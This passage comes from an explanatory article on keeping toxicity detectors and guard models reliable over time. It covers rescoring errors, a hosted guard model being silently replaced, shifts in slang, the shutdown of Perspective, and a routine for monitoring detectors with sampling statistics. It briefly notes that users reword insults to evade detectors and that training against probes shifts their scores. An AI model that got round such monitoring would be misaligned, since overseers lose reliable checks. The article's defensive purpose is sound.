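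A subtler error occurs when researchers rescore a model's continuations with a new version of the detector but keep the old labels for the prompts. The "toxic" group then still contains thousands of prompts that the new version scores as harmless. Those prompts rarely lead to toxic text, so the model looks safer than it would if the new version had scored both the prompts and the continuations.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing model outputs along with their scores and the scoring date. Benchmark maintainers should also rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model. If any control scores change, the maintainers should rescore the earlier models or mark their results as outdated.

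Hosted guard models carry the same risk. According to TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026*, Google will answer requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a cheaper model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 1 December 2026. A developer who uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage of a cascade would get verdicts from a model that nobody had tested for that job, and most requests would still succeed.

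### When words change their meaning

A pinned detector gives consistent scores but gradually becomes outdated as the language changes. In a post accompanying its *Free Toxicity Dataset (September 2022)* (2022), Surge AI gives the example of "let's go Brandon", which became a coded insult against Joe Biden. His supporters then adapted it into an approving meme, "Dark Brandon". A detector trained before the first phrase spread would classify it as a harmless cheer. One trained on the insults might learn a large weight for "Brandon" and flag the approving posts.

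Old labels can therefore become wrong as well as incomplete, so the developer has to add new examples and also search the old data for the phrase and relabel the examples that contain it. Some users reword insults to get past a detector, which can make its true positive rate fall faster than ordinary changes in language would.

Updating a detector makes its new scores harder to compare with its old ones. The simplest solution is to run the old and new versions side by side for a while and publish both sets of scores, so that readers can tell how much of a change comes from the detector.

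### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026 and that the company won't offer direct help with migration. Jigsaw accepted requests for larger quotas only until February 2026, so anyone still rescoring a large archive must work within an existing quota. Jigsaw explains that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has become more capable. Discourse, a forum platform with a Perspective plugin, advises its users to switch to moderation by general language models.

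Hartmann and colleagues surveyed the research that depends on the service. From 768 database records and some citation searches, they identified 241 papers:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for comparison with other detectors | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Critiques of the tool | 18 |

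The closure matters most for the 140 papers that used Perspective to evaluate models, measure discussions or filter data, because their findings depend directly on its scores. Tech Brew reported in 2023 that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used the tool to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

To preserve some of this, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and released the results for 5.9 million texts. Most of the texts that Perspective failed to score were in languages it doesn't support. The archive contains scores and record identifiers but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets. It also includes the time of each query, because Perspective doesn't provide its version number.

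A developer can run a new detector on the archived texts and fit a curve from its scores to Perspective's, much as in the recalibration of election tweets. The curve would help with interpreting older results, but it can't reproduce the score Perspective would have given a new chatbot reply, especially since much of the archive is human comments. It would also carry over Perspective's biases.

Hartmann and colleagues also propose ten requirements for a successor:

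| Requirement | What the maintainers should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | give each version a citable number and record it with every result |
| Validity | state what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | accept the speaker, the target and earlier messages as input |
| Uncertainty | return a score that reflects how much people agree |
| Multilinguality | test each language and report it separately |
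| Independence | keep the tool open source and separate from vendors and the systems it grades |
| Transparency | publish weights, training data and annotation rules |
| Legitimacy | define toxicity with the affected communities and record disagreements |
| Accountability | have outsiders audit the tool, and publish the results and fixes |
| Sustainability | get funding from several institutions |

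They judge that no existing classifier is both reproducible and valid. That standard is for a tool shared by a whole research field. A single developer can meet much of it by downloading an open guard model, saving its exact version and storing every policy prompt with its date.

Some of the requirements conflict. Information about speakers and targets would help a detector recognise counterspeech, but collecting it creates a privacy risk for the people most exposed to abuse. Nobody has yet built a tool that meets these requirements, and Hartmann and colleagues didn't estimate the cost. They cite Dynabench as a precedent for a better handover. This benchmarking platform began at Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing.

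### A maintenance routine

A developer can catch most of these problems with a fixed routine:

1. **Pin every version.** Save the detector's weights, threshold and rescaling numbers, the labelling rule or policy prompt, and the version and system prompt of the monitored model. Store the scoring date with every score.
2. **Keep a fixed test set.** Include ordinary replies, hard negatives, polite insults and examples for each group and language. Never train on it, and score it again every week and after every change.
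3. **Label fresh traffic every month.** Draw random samples from both the flagged and the unflagged replies, and have annotators label them without seeing the scores.
4. **Keep a log of appeals.** Record which flags reviewers overturn, along with the language and topic. The log can reveal a new kind of false alarm quickly, but it contains no missed insults.
5. **Decide in advance what triggers a repair.** Otherwise it is tempting to explain away each bad result.

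Comparing results on the fixed test set with results on live traffic helps to locate a problem. If scores on the fixed texts change, the cause is the detector or, for a probe, the model whose activations it uses. If those scores stay the same but the system flags twice as many live replies, the users or the model's replies have probably changed. Even if the scores and the flag rate both stay the same, the detector may be missing a new kind of insult, which can only be discovered with fresh labels.

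A detector can miss most toxic replies even when a large sample of unflagged replies contains none. Suppose annotators read 3,000 unflagged replies and find no toxic ones. As with false flags, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, or 0.1 per cent here. At that rate, a million unflagged replies would include about 1,000 toxic ones. If the detector correctly flagged 700, its true positive rate could be as low as 41 per cent.

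Labelling 3,000 replies every month would lower the limit to about 0.025 per cent after four months if none of them were toxic and neither the model nor the language had changed. Developers can find misses sooner by also sampling heavily from replies that score just below the threshold. They must then weight each reply by how many unflagged replies it represents, or the estimated rate will be far too high.

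Triggers for investigating a detector should allow for sampling error. If precision was 58 per cent at launch and annotators label 200 flagged replies a month, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. A fall to 55 per cent is unremarkable, but a result below 51 per cent justifies an investigation. A new model version, a cluster of overturned flags in one language or any change in the fixed-set scores should also trigger one.

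The developer should check the threshold first, since both studies of training against probes found that scores can shift while toxic or harmful examples still rank above harmless ones. If the AUC on freshly labelled replies is as high as before, a new threshold is probably enough. If it has fallen, the developer should relabel phrases whose meaning has changed, add the fresh examples and retrain. Those examples should include the random sample as well as the appeals, because training only on overturned flags will make the detector steadily more lenient.
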